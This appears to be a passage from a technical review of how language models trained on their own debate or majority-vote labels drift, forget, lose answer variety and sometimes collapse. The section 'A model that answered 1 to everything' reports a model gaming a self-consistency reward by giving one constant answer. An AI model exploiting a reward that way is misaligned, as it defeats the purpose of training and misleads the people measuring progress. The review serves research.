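Because drift and forgetting fell together, Srivastava and colleagues lower the temperature from 0.7 in the first round to 0.3 in later rounds for models with up to 3 billion weights. They say this cuts drift by a third and recovers up to 76% of the lost performance. The text gives no scores or divergences for either temperature, and it doesn't name the task behind the 76%. If the task is GSM8K, where the loss was 2 points, the recovery is about 1.5 points, not much more than the test's standard error of 1.2.

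It is also unclear which temperature they changed. It was probably the debate temperature, since GRPO at temperature 0 would have only identical solutions to compare.

If the debate temperature was what varied, the quality of the labels changed along with the drift. After one round of training, three copies of Qwen-1.5B debating at low temperature got 69.1% of GSM8K and 56.6% of GSM-Plus right. In the setting labelled "Exp", which one part of the appendix describes as higher temperature, they got 46.3% and 22.1%. These are test scores, but if the second round's training labels were about as accurate, nearly four in five of the high-temperature labels on GSM-Plus were wrong. The trained model alone scored 55.9% on GSM-Plus, so a second round would have trained it towards answers much worse than its own.

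At the other extreme, identical copies at temperature 0 should all give the same answer, so they would have nothing to debate. The model would then train on answers it already favours and drift little, because few labels would differ from its own answers. So poor labels could explain the losses at high temperature, and having little new to learn could explain the small drift at low temperature. To isolate drift, Srivastava and colleagues could have kept one set of debates and varied only the strength of the KL penalty. They call the penalty a key factor in avoiding catastrophic forgetting but report no run without it.

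The appendix offers a partial check, with second-round training runs at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Models scored higher at 0.2 in 9 of 16 matched pairs. Llama-3B did better at 0.2 in all four of its pairs, once by 29 points. Qwen-3B did slightly better at 0.8 every time, and Qwen-1.5B did better at 0.2 on GSM8K but at 0.8 on GSM-Plus. A lower temperature seems useful for a model close to collapse, but the evidence that it helps in general is weak.

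On GSM-Plus, GRPO kept the divergence below 0.24 for every model size, while DPO averaged 0.43. GRPO also produced more accurate models, and Srivastava and colleagues credit the way it scores each solution relative to its group. However, the GRPO runs had a KL penalty on each update and learned from fresh solutions, either of which could have limited drift. The comparison covers accuracy only on GSM-Plus, so it doesn't show whether the DPO models lost more of their other abilities.

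### Evidence that drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the idea more directly. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen-2.5-3B on maths, science or software tool use, some with SFT and some with GRPO. They then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks, including everyday reasoning and programming. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty, while SFT reached similar scores on the new task but weakened older abilities.

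They found that forgetting followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on questions from the new task. In the language models, a curve based on the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much smaller network, which learned to classify digits as odd or even after earlier training on pictures of clothes, it accounted for 96%. The total change in the network's weights accounted for only 34%. (They use KL(old ‖ new), the reverse of the formula given earlier, but in the small network both directions worked well.)

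The small network also allowed something close to a causal test. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image, so many sets of labels are equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels required the least divergence from the starting model, then trained the network on them with SFT. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning (RL), the family of reward-based methods that includes GRPO. Forgetting therefore depended heavily on the choice of labels, not on SFT alone.

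Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to its learning from answers the model already gives, called *on-policy* data. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A with probability 0.4 and by method B with probability 0.2, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. If training rewards any correct answer, it can raise both probabilities in proportion, to 0.67 and 0.33. The divergence KL(new ‖ old) is then ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. SFT on a textbook that uses only method B would also make the model always right, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-right solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model.

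The proof holds for whatever answer the reward counts as right. If debaters agree on $26 for the duck problem, RL will find the smallest change that makes the model answer $26. Staying close to the original may protect the model's other abilities, but it won't correct the label. The theorem covers only a single training run with a fixed reward. Debate training changes the labels every round, so a series of small steps could still end far from the original model.

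Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data protects older abilities, but they found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which in a linear fit would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one case, Qwen-2.5-1.5B moved three times as far from its starting point after SFT on a larger model's answers as after SFT on its own correct answers, but it lost less accuracy on other tasks (11.9 points against 14.0). The researchers estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation.

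They also compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty and found similar forgetting in nearly every setting. Using on-policy data made a much larger difference. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO caused no drop and improved its MMLU score more than SFT did.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with self-generated data are the closest to debate training. Models trained only on correct answers they had generated before training forgot a lot, but models that generated new answers at the start of each pass through the questions forgot little or nothing. Debate training also generates new data every round, so it may be partly protected from forgetting too. However, Chen and colleagues used true answers to remove mistakes, while debate training keeps any mistake that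 wins the vote.

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies made RL look safer than it is, partly by using old benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data. In their sequence of five tasks, SFT models averaged 62.8% accuracy immediately after learning each task and 40.3% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. For GRPO without a KL penalty, the average fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. RL forgot less than SFT, but its loss of about 11 points does not seem minor.

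Their explanation concerns where the divergence is measured. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

*B* × √(*H* × KL / 2),

where *B* is the range of the reward, *H* is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the *old* task's questions. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar. The guarantee is loose in any case. With a reward of 0 or 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.001 per token, it allows accuracy to fall by up to 32 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise measures divergence on the tasks that a model should retain. A low divergence on maths questions, then, is weak evidence that a debate-trained model has kept its everyday knowledge.

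Model size doesn't reliably predict how much a model forgets, either. *CFA* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-VL models of three sizes with GRPO and a variant called GSPO. After training on a navigation task, the 4-billion-parameter model lost at most 1.2 points on any other benchmark with GRPO and 2.2 with GSPO. The largest loss was 40.5 points for the 2-billion model and 15 to 23 points for the 8-billion model. But when the 4-billion model trained on puzzles or medical questions instead, it lost 25 to 39 points on its worst-affected benchmark.

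### Remedies that act on drift

**Anchoring** penalises a model for moving away from an earlier version. The choice of version matters when training continues for many rounds. Suppose a model's probability of answering an old question correctly falls from 0.9 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.6. The divergence is 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 for the three steps, but 0.31 between the first and last models. A penalty measured from the previous round's model would therefore stay small throughout the decline. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem by anchoring to the original model in every round.

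In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a method that resets the anchor each round. They also studied 15 rounds of R-Zero, a system in which a model writes its own questions and trains on majority answers. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began a clear decline at round 9. Their measure of new information in each round's data had dropped to zero by round 3. The measure adds the divergence from the previous round's data to the change in the data's randomness, so it can be zero when the data is still changing but becoming less varied. A small value therefore does not show that training has become safe.

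Evidence on the standard KL penalty is mixed. In the five-task experiment by Luo, Wang and colleagues, adding it to GRPO raised the 4-billion model's final average from 48.5% to 52.2%, but it gave no consistent benefit across model sizes and made new tasks harder to learn. They got better results with a method that, after each task, marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them. With this method the average fell from 69.7% to 67.3%, while with GSPO it fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left the final average at 56.2%, so the benefit depended on which weights were protected. They tested the method on a series of different tasks, and it may work less well when every round trains on the same kind of question.

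Lowering the temperature in later rounds is easy, but it can leave the model with little to learn, as the levelling off on GSM-Plus at temperature 0 suggests. Raising it doesn't reliably help either. When Luo, Huang and colleagues generated new training questions at higher temperatures, the wording became more varied, but the questions were not reliably more useful for training.

**Replay** mixes some old data into each new round, so that training directly rewards the old behaviour. Chaudhry and colleagues stored up to 5% of the data from previous tasks and found that even a few examples per task helped their classifiers, especially to tell new classes from old ones. A debate-trained model could replay science or everyday-knowledge questions alongside maths. Forgetting would then have to be measured on other questions that the model had never trained on.

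**Restarting** means training the original model again in every round and carrying over only the data. Zelikman and colleagues did this in STaR. Luo, Huang and colleagues combine it with replay by training each new model from the same base on all the data collected so far. Their method, which also aims questions at the model's weaknesses and uses a stronger model to check the answers, raised Qwen-3-4B's average over four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%. Restarting keeps drift in the weights from accumulating, but wrong labels from one round's model can still reach the next through the data.

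Continuing from the latest model isn't always harmful. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of SFT in which each model learned from its predecessor's solutions, without replay or restarts. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K rose every round, from 41.9% to 52.5%, 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6%. They kept only solutions with correct answers. When they trained for one round without this check, accuracy reached only 45.1%. They also used a very low learning rate, which probably limited drift, and they didn't test whether the models got worse at other subjects. Their results suggest that accurate labels can matter more for the trained task than where each round starts, but none of these papers compares restarting with continuing on the same debate labels.

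## Loss of variety in the model's answers

Besides drift, another proposed cause of the lost accuracy is that a model's answers become too alike. Training on the consensus makes the winning reasoning more common, so copies of the model have less to disagree about in the next debate. Many experiments have found that repeated training reduces variety. It is harder to show that this lowers accuracy, because some models became more accurate as their answers became more alike.

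### How training on the consensus narrows a model

Suppose a model has three methods for a certain kind of problem. It uses method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Solutions by method A match the consensus 90% of the time, those by B 60% and those by C 30%. SFT keeps only the matching solutions. If the trained model then uses each method as often as it appears among them, A's share after one round is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.18 + 0.06), or 65%. With the same matching rates, three rounds give:

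| | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of method A | 50% | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| Share of method B | 30% | 26% | 20% | 15% |
| Share of method C | 20% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Solutions that match the consensus | 69% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Chance that two copies use different methods | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| Chance that at least one of three copies uses C | 49% | 24% | 10% | 4% |

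If the consensus is right, training raises accuracy from 69% to 85%. But when an unusual problem can only be solved by method C, the chance that at least one copy in a three-way debate tries it falls from 49% before training to 4% after three rounds.

Reward-based training can reduce the variety of a model's solutions even when its methods are equally good. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the model writes some correct solutions more often than others, so training reinforces those more often and their lead grows. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* that when the labels come from a vote, a wrong consensus is harder to overturn once correct alternatives are rare.

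Similar answers also make a debate less informative. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of independent answers. The standard formula for this number is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of answers and ρ is their average correlation. Three answers count as three if they are uncorrelated, as 1.5 if their average correlation is 0.5, and as about 1.07 if it is 0.9.

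Debate makes a model's answers less varied even without training. In creative writing, *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that debates improved quality but made the results of separate debates more alike. It attributes this to the copies having identical prompts and all reading one another's answers, which exposes every copy to the majority view. A model that argues against its own answers runs a similar risk. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) guards against "trivial agreement" by hiding the true answer from the opposing turn and leaving out questions that are too easy or too hard.

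*Debate, Train, Evolve* doesn't measure variety, but its scores for Qwen-7B on GSM-Plus partly fit this account. Before training, three debating copies beat a single copy by 5.6 points. After one round of training, their lead over the best trained model had shrunk to between 1.7 and 3.1 points, as it would if the copies had become more alike. After two rounds, the debates did worse than a single copy. Similarity alone doesn't explain this, because debating would neither help nor hurt identical copies.

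### Training several models on separate data

Subramaniam and colleagues trained six copies of a model separately to preserve variety in the answers. They used the same 500 MATH problems in all five rounds of training. Three copies, the *generators*, wrote the first answers. The other three, the *critics*, revised them in the next debate turn, and a majority vote decided the final answer.

Each generator then trains only on its own first answers that matched the vote. Each critic trains on records of its own side of the debates in which either the first answer didn't match the vote but the revised one did, or the answer matched throughout. For comparison, Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on the debate solutions that matched the vote.

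With separate models, Phi-3's accuracy (4 billion weights) rose from 45.6% before training to 58.8% after one round and 66.0% after five. Mistral's (7 billion weights) rose from 16.6% to 22.5% and then 28.2%. The single model's accuracy levelled off after the first round and then fell, which Subramaniam and colleagues attribute to the model becoming "fixated on a small range of responses".

They track variety with two main measures:

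- *Negative log-likelihood* is minus the logarithm of the probability that one model gives to another model's solution. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.6, the value is 0.51 per token; at 0.4 it is 0.92. A high value means that the model would rarely have written that solution itself.
- *Embedding dissimilarity* uses a separate language model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two lists, so identical texts score 0. It covers only solutions that match the final vote, and so reflects different routes to the same answer.

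Over five rounds, the negative log-likelihood rose among the separately trained models and the embedding dissimilarity stayed about level. Both measures fell sharply for the single model. A simpler measure, the share of copies that disagree with the majority answer, held steady for the separate models and fell for the single one.

Separate data sets keep the models different because no model has to imitate another's solutions. If the first generator happens to favour algebra and the second works backwards from the answer, each practises its own approach. Subramaniam and colleagues illustrate this with a small mathematical model. Each language model has a skill *S* in each of three topics, starting at about a third. Every round updates each skill by

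*S* → *S* × (1 + *S* / sum of the three skills),

then rescales the three so that they add up to 1. A small lead grows: skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 become about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 after five rounds.

In this mathematical model, each language model narrows just as a single one would, and the group stays varied only if its members favour different topics. The formula leaves that to chance. If three models each settled on one of three topics at random, they would cover all three only two times in nine.

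The measures of variety have a similar limitation because they compare the debaters with one another. Copies of a single model differ mainly through random sampling, so their answers become more alike as the model becomes more certain. Separately trained models can each become more certain and still disagree, so the results show that the group stayed varied but not that each model kept its full range of methods.

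### How much of the gain comes from variety

With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Between the first and fifth rounds, scores rose by 7.2 points for Phi-3 and 5.7 for Mistral, a little more than twice the standard error of a difference between two such scores. These rises are probably real, but the standard errors account only for the limited number of problems, and another training run might give different results.

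Subramaniam and colleagues also plot accuracy against embedding dissimilarity and find that the two are correlated across rounds. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because both fell as the single model trained, and anything else that changed steadily over the rounds would also correlate with accuracy.

The systems also differ in size, with six sets of trained weights in one and a single set in the other. In the detailed one-round comparison on MATH, the six-model system led by 2.0 points for Phi-3, 3.3 for Mistral and 5.0 for LLaMA-3. Debating alone does not explain this lead, because the single model debated with copies of itself. But without trained critics, three separately trained generators scored below the single model with every base model tested, by 0.2 points for Phi-3 and Mistral, 1.9 for LLaMA-3 and 6.0 for GPT-3.5. The first-round lead therefore seems to come more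 from specialised critics than from varied first answers. Variety may matter more in later rounds, for which the paper has no such breakdown. A run with six models trained on shared data would help to separate the effect of variety from that of extra weights.

Raising the single model's sampling temperature to 2 made its answers more random, but the model still did worse than the separately trained models in every comparison, probably because many of the extra answers were wrong.

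*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) provides direct evidence, from outside training, against a large benefit from varied debaters. It reports more than 5,500 runs with 23 models on five tasks. Giving copies of one model different personas lowered accuracy, and giving them different temperatures had no effect. Teams of different models did better, but a majority vote without any discussion produced the whole benefit. Variety could still help repeated training by making the vote that supplies the labels more accurate.

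A single model can keep more of its variety if its training data are selected to be diverse. With *DIVE* (2025), a method that does this, a model's outputs were more diverse than under the ordinary procedure in every round and by all six measures, and the gap grew over time.

### What pass@1 and pass@k show

Accuracy on one answer per question can hide a loss of alternatives, so researchers also test models with several attempts. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

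pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and the reported figure is the average over all problems. In practice, researchers sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random *k* of the *n* include a correct one.

In a hypothetical test of two problems, a model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 20% of the time before training. Its pass@1 is 35%, and its pass@16 is almost 99%. After training, it solves the first problem 95% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but pass@16 falls to 50% because extra attempts no longer help with the second problem. Losing that solution could matter in a debate, because copies of the model that never produce a correct answer cannot persuade each other of it.

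High pass@*k* scores need care on multiple-choice tests. Guessing at random among five options, as on CommonsenseQA, gives a pass@16 of 97%.

Pass@*k* also doesn't measure variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the metric depends only on how often the model is right. A model that solves a problem half of the time has the same pass@*k* whether it uses one method or five.

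### Self-improvement reversal

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, use the term *self-improvement reversal* for cases where a model's benchmark accuracy rises while its broader abilities decline. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights for several rounds on maths, everyday knowledge and programming, using iterative SFT, iterative DPO, or the two in alternation (SFT-DPO). They used no debates and checked solutions against the true answers, so wrong labels can't explain their results.

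In their closer analysis, Mistral-7B scored 61.8% on GSM8K after initial training on the data sets' own solutions. Its best later scores were 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with SFT-DPO. At the same time, its answers became less varied by three measures: the share of distinct word sequences, the dissimilarity of embeddings, and the share of distinct equations. This happened with all three training methods, among both correct and incorrect answers.

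Wu and colleagues then tested the GSM8K-trained models on the algebra problems in MATH, which are harder and which the models had not practised. Accuracy fell under iterative SFT and SFT-DPO but rose under iterative DPO. To see where the changes came from, they compared the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels, using

group disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1.

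Disparity grew under all three methods. The improvement under DPO came from easier problems, at the expense of harder ones.

They suggest that the loss of variety may have caused the poorer transfer. It can't be a sufficient cause, though, because variety also fell under DPO, where overall transfer improved. In their experiment with LLaMA-2-70B, a much larger model, answers also became less varied under SFT-DPO, yet accuracy on MATH rose.

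They also looked at the test problems that a later model solved and the first-round model had missed. With up to 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. So most of the gain apparently came from choosing correct answers more reliably, not from solving problems that had been out of reach. (For CommonsenseQA, guessing alone would produce this result.)

### Does the reversal persist under reinforcement learning?

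Much of the later work uses RL with true answers. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL-trained models did better than their untrained versions at small *k* but worse once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set and tested it on two harder collections of problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

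Their explanation starts with the small number of attempts the model makes at each problem in training. If it succeeds once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it still pushes the model towards the solutions it already produces most often. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the harder tests.

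A model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

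RL is more like debate training when the labels come from a majority vote. Zhou and colleagues compared two such methods. TTRL rewards a model for matching the majority of its own answers. Their own method, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but gives extra credit for unusual reasoning. They trained both on the MATH training problems, without the correct answers. Each cell gives the change in pass@1 from the untrained model, then the change in pass@16, in percentage points. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions.

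| Model and method | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TTRL | +8.0 / −2.7 | +2.1 / −9.2 | +1.3 / −1.4 | +3.2 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, EVOL-RL | +12.6 / +3.7 | +10.7 / +15.2 | +12.0 / +9.9 | +12.1 / +5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, TTRL | +17.5 / −0.4 | +4.7 / −1.8 | +7.4 / +5.1 | +14.9 / −3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, EVOL-RL | +20.0 / +2.6 | +14.0 / +12.3 | +13.4 / +12.3 | +16.8 / +8.5 |

TTRL raised pass@1 in all eight comparisons and lowered pass@16 in six. Some of the drops are tiny, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, but the pattern is consistent with the model's answers becoming less varied. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller model on the AIME 2024 problems, it scored 16.7% on them in both pass@1 and pass@16. It solved the same five problems every time and never solved the other 25, so making more attempts no longer helped.

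EVOL-RL is the best evidence here that preserving variety can improve accuracy, since it raised both scores in every comparison in the table. But it combines the novelty reward with two other changes, which encourage less certain word choices and let rare successful solutions gain probability faster. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 41.9% to 34.8%, and removing either of the other two changes lowered it slightly more.

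The source of the labels seems to affect how quickly variety disappears. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the number of different answers per question fell sharply under a majority-vote reward but stayed higher and steadier under a reward based on true answers.

GRPO with true answers can reduce the variety of a model's answers. Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K problems with GRPO and, separately, with SFT on its own shortest correct solutions. GRPO reduced the number of different answers per question, while SFT increased it. This was partly because the GRPO model made fewer mistakes, but its correct solutions were also about 15% less varied in wording than those of the SFT models. The GRPO model was still more accurate, with a pass@1 of 63% against 57%, while pass@32 was about 97% for both. However, Rath and colleagues also cite a study of larger models in which GRPO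 made word choices more varied.

Some of the lost variety is only in the wording. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) counted 3.2 different openings in 16 responses from an RL-trained model and 15.6 from the untrained one. When the untrained model wrote the answers but the RL model chose the token at a few points, most of the gain in accuracy remained, with more varied output and a higher pass@256. Much of the loss of variety therefore seems unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

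With enough training, pass@1 can fall as well. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write code using REINFORCE, an older RL method, and an automatic grader. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. In ten short runs, GRPO ended with higher accuracy than REINFORCE (20.7% against 11.8%), but under both methods accuracy fell about 17 points from its peak within each run. Lin interprets the collapse as a narrowing of the model's solutions.

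Wang and colleagues measured that narrowing in their 15-round R-Zero experiment, where the model trains on majority answers. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 (peak accuracy) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

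Pass@1 fell along with variety, unlike in Wu and colleagues' reversal. Lower accuracy explains some of the decline in distinct paths, because a model with fewer correct answers has fewer correct paths. But between rounds 4 and 15, correct answers fell by a third, while distinct correct paths fell by almost half. The number of paths had already fallen slightly between rounds 3 and 4, while accuracy was still rising. Simpler measures based on repeated phrases fluctuated throughout the experiment and did not clearly show the decline.

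## When the majority is wrong, and when majority labels are good enough

A third possible cause of the lost accuracy is wrong labels. When the majority makes a mistake, the model learns it, and copies of the trained model are then more likely to agree on it in the next debate. The reward measures agreement, so it rises whether the copies agree on right answers or wrong ones. In some experiments, majority labels eventually ruined the model. In others, including three rounds of debate training, they worked about as well as correct answers.

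### How voting amplifies right and wrong answers

Suppose three copies answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right when at least two copies are, which has probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Copies that are right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. Copies that are right 40% of the time produce one only 35.2% of the time. Suppose also that each training round makes a single copy as accurate as the votes it learned from. Three rounds then give:

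| | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions: accuracy | 70.0% | 78.4% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Easier questions: average reward | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Harder questions: accuracy | 40.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 19.7% |
| Harder questions: average reward | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The reward is 1 for a copy whose answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. On the harder questions, the reward rises while accuracy halves. On a test with equal numbers of easier and harder questions, overall accuracy would rise from 55.0% to 58.2% over two rounds, then slip to 57.9% in the third, while the reward would rise in every round.

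The tipping point is 50% only because there are two possible answers. When a question has many possible answers, the copies' wrong answers may differ. If they never match, and the program breaks three-way ties at random, the majority is right with probability *p* + *p*² − *p*³. Copies that are right 40% of the time would produce a correct label 49.6% of the time, so training would help. Voting does harm only if copies tend to make the same mistake. Forgetting the muffins in the duck problem gives $26 every time, so $26 can win the vote. Random slips in arithmetic are less likely to win because they tend to give different numbers.

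Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they find the same questions hard. Suppose three copies vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 95% of the time on half of them and 45% on the other half, or 70% overall. The majority is then right 99.3% of the time on the first half and 42.5% on the second, or 70.9% overall. Voting gains 0.9 points, instead of the 8.4 it would gain if all the questions were equally hard. Adding more copies doesn't solve this, because a larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, and on some questions that answer is wrong. Training copies on separate data, as Subramaniam and colleagues do, may make their mistakes less alike.

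Debate can also create a wrong majority where there was none. In an example from Samanta and colleagues, a family's flight leaves at 8 pm, they should arrive two hours early, and the trip to the terminal takes an hour. Three copies of an untrained model work out when the family must leave home, and answer 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. The third answer is right. After reading the others' solutions, the first copy switches to 9 pm, an hour after take-off, and 9 pm wins the vote. The third copy correctly explains the others' error but is outnumbered. MACA's preference training would use the third copy's solution as an example of what to avoid.

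### A model that answered 1 to everything

The clearest example of collapse comes from a study that didn't use debate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among its own answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and every solution with the most common answer earned a reward of 1. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others.

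When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level maths problems, its accuracy on three separate competition tests at first rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the original model's level and three quarters of what training with true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model was giving 1 as its answer to every problem, along with incoherent text.

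A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. This failure is more extreme than the one in the three-copy example, where the model settles on a separate wrong answer to each hard question.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large training set makes the shortcut more likely, because new problems keep arriving and the model finds a single rule that gives consistent answers to all of them. When they trained on only the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model settled on one answer per problem, the reward stopped changing, and accuracy did not fall.

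The collapse also depends on when the labels are made. In another experiment, the labels were majority votes taken from the untrained model and kept fixed throughout training. Accuracy reached about the same level as with updated labels, and training stayed stable. With fixed labels, a model that always answers 1 is rewarded only on the questions whose stored answer is 1.

Debate training falls between these two arrangements. In both Debate, Train, Evolve and MACA, the debates determine the labels before the model trains on them, so the model can't raise its reward within a round by changing the majority answer. But the updated model produces the next round's labels, so mistakes can still build up across rounds. Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with stored labels suggests that updating the labels may add risk without adding much accuracy, though it used simple votes rather than debates.

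### Easy questions and hard questions

Shafayat and colleagues also prevented the collapse by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by how often the untrained model got them right, which requires true answers, or by how often its answers agreed, which doesn't. With either selection, accuracy held up through three passes over the data, or about 1,090 steps, well past the point where accuracy had peaked in training on the full set. The model also became about as accurate as one trained with true answers on all of DAPO. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed when trained on the full set, but not when trained on the same easy problems.

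One explanation, based on the three-copy arithmetic, is that the majority is usually right on easy questions, so training strengthens correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the reward on the easy problems quickly settled at about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from any change, including a harmful one. They note that longer training might still cause a collapse.

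Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite choice in *AERO*. They have a model write 1,000 new questions each round and answer each of them 16 times. They then discard the questions on which its answers are close to random, as well as those on which its answers mostly agree, because the model has little to learn from these easy questions even though their labels are safer. When they removed this filter, Qwen2.5-7B's best average over nine benchmarks fell from 48.5% to 45.8%, almost back to the untrained model's 45.7%.

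Labels for harder questions are also less accurate. Gao and colleagues compared majority votes with their own method of labelling. They tell the model that its most common answer is wrong and have it solve the question again, then do the same with its second most common answer. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, the question is not used to train the model's answers. These are the percentages of correct labels:

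| Training round | Majority vote | AERO's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 61.0 |
| 5 | 35.1 | 50.9 |

By round 5, nearly two thirds of the majority labels were wrong, but self-reinforcing mistakes aren't the only possible cause. The model writes harder questions as it improves, so label accuracy would fall even if the model had learned nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues also don't specify whether the votes came from a model trained on majority labels or from the one trained with their own method. If they came from the model trained with their own method, training on majority labels can't have caused the decline.

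The comparison between the columns has problems too. The questions have no official answers, so Gao and colleagues used answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, as the reference. Their method also skips questions where the new solutions disagree, probably the hardest ones, and they don't say whether both columns cover the same questions.

Qwen2.5-7B improved even with poor labels. With majority votes in place of AERO's labels, it reached 46.9%, 1.2 points above its untrained score. That figure comes from the best of five rounds, so accuracy could have fallen afterward.

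### Why the same reward works on some models and fails on others

Most of these results come from Qwen models, whose developers trained them on a lot of mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and problems about graphs (networks of points and links). They used GRPO with three kinds of limited feedback: very few training problems, partly wrong labels, and rewards computed from the model's own outputs, as in majority voting. Qwen models improved on maths and science under all three. Llama models generally did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in training text.

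The models that failed tended to reach their maximum training reward early. When Rahman and colleagues trained on eight maths problems with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem test. Llama-3.2-3B took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. In another experiment, they varied the share of corrupted labels from 0 to 90%. Llama's training reward hardly changed, which suggests that it was memorising whatever answers it was given. Its accuracy on new maths problems was lower once half or more of the labels were wrong.

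Whether a model's written steps supported its final answer was a better predictor of success than how varied its answers were. Variety did not predict success, since the Llama models kept more varied answers than the Qwen models throughout training but learned less that carried over to new problems. A small Llama model improved under all three kinds of feedback after Rahman and colleagues first trained it on worked-out reasoning, but not after they trained it on final solutions alone.

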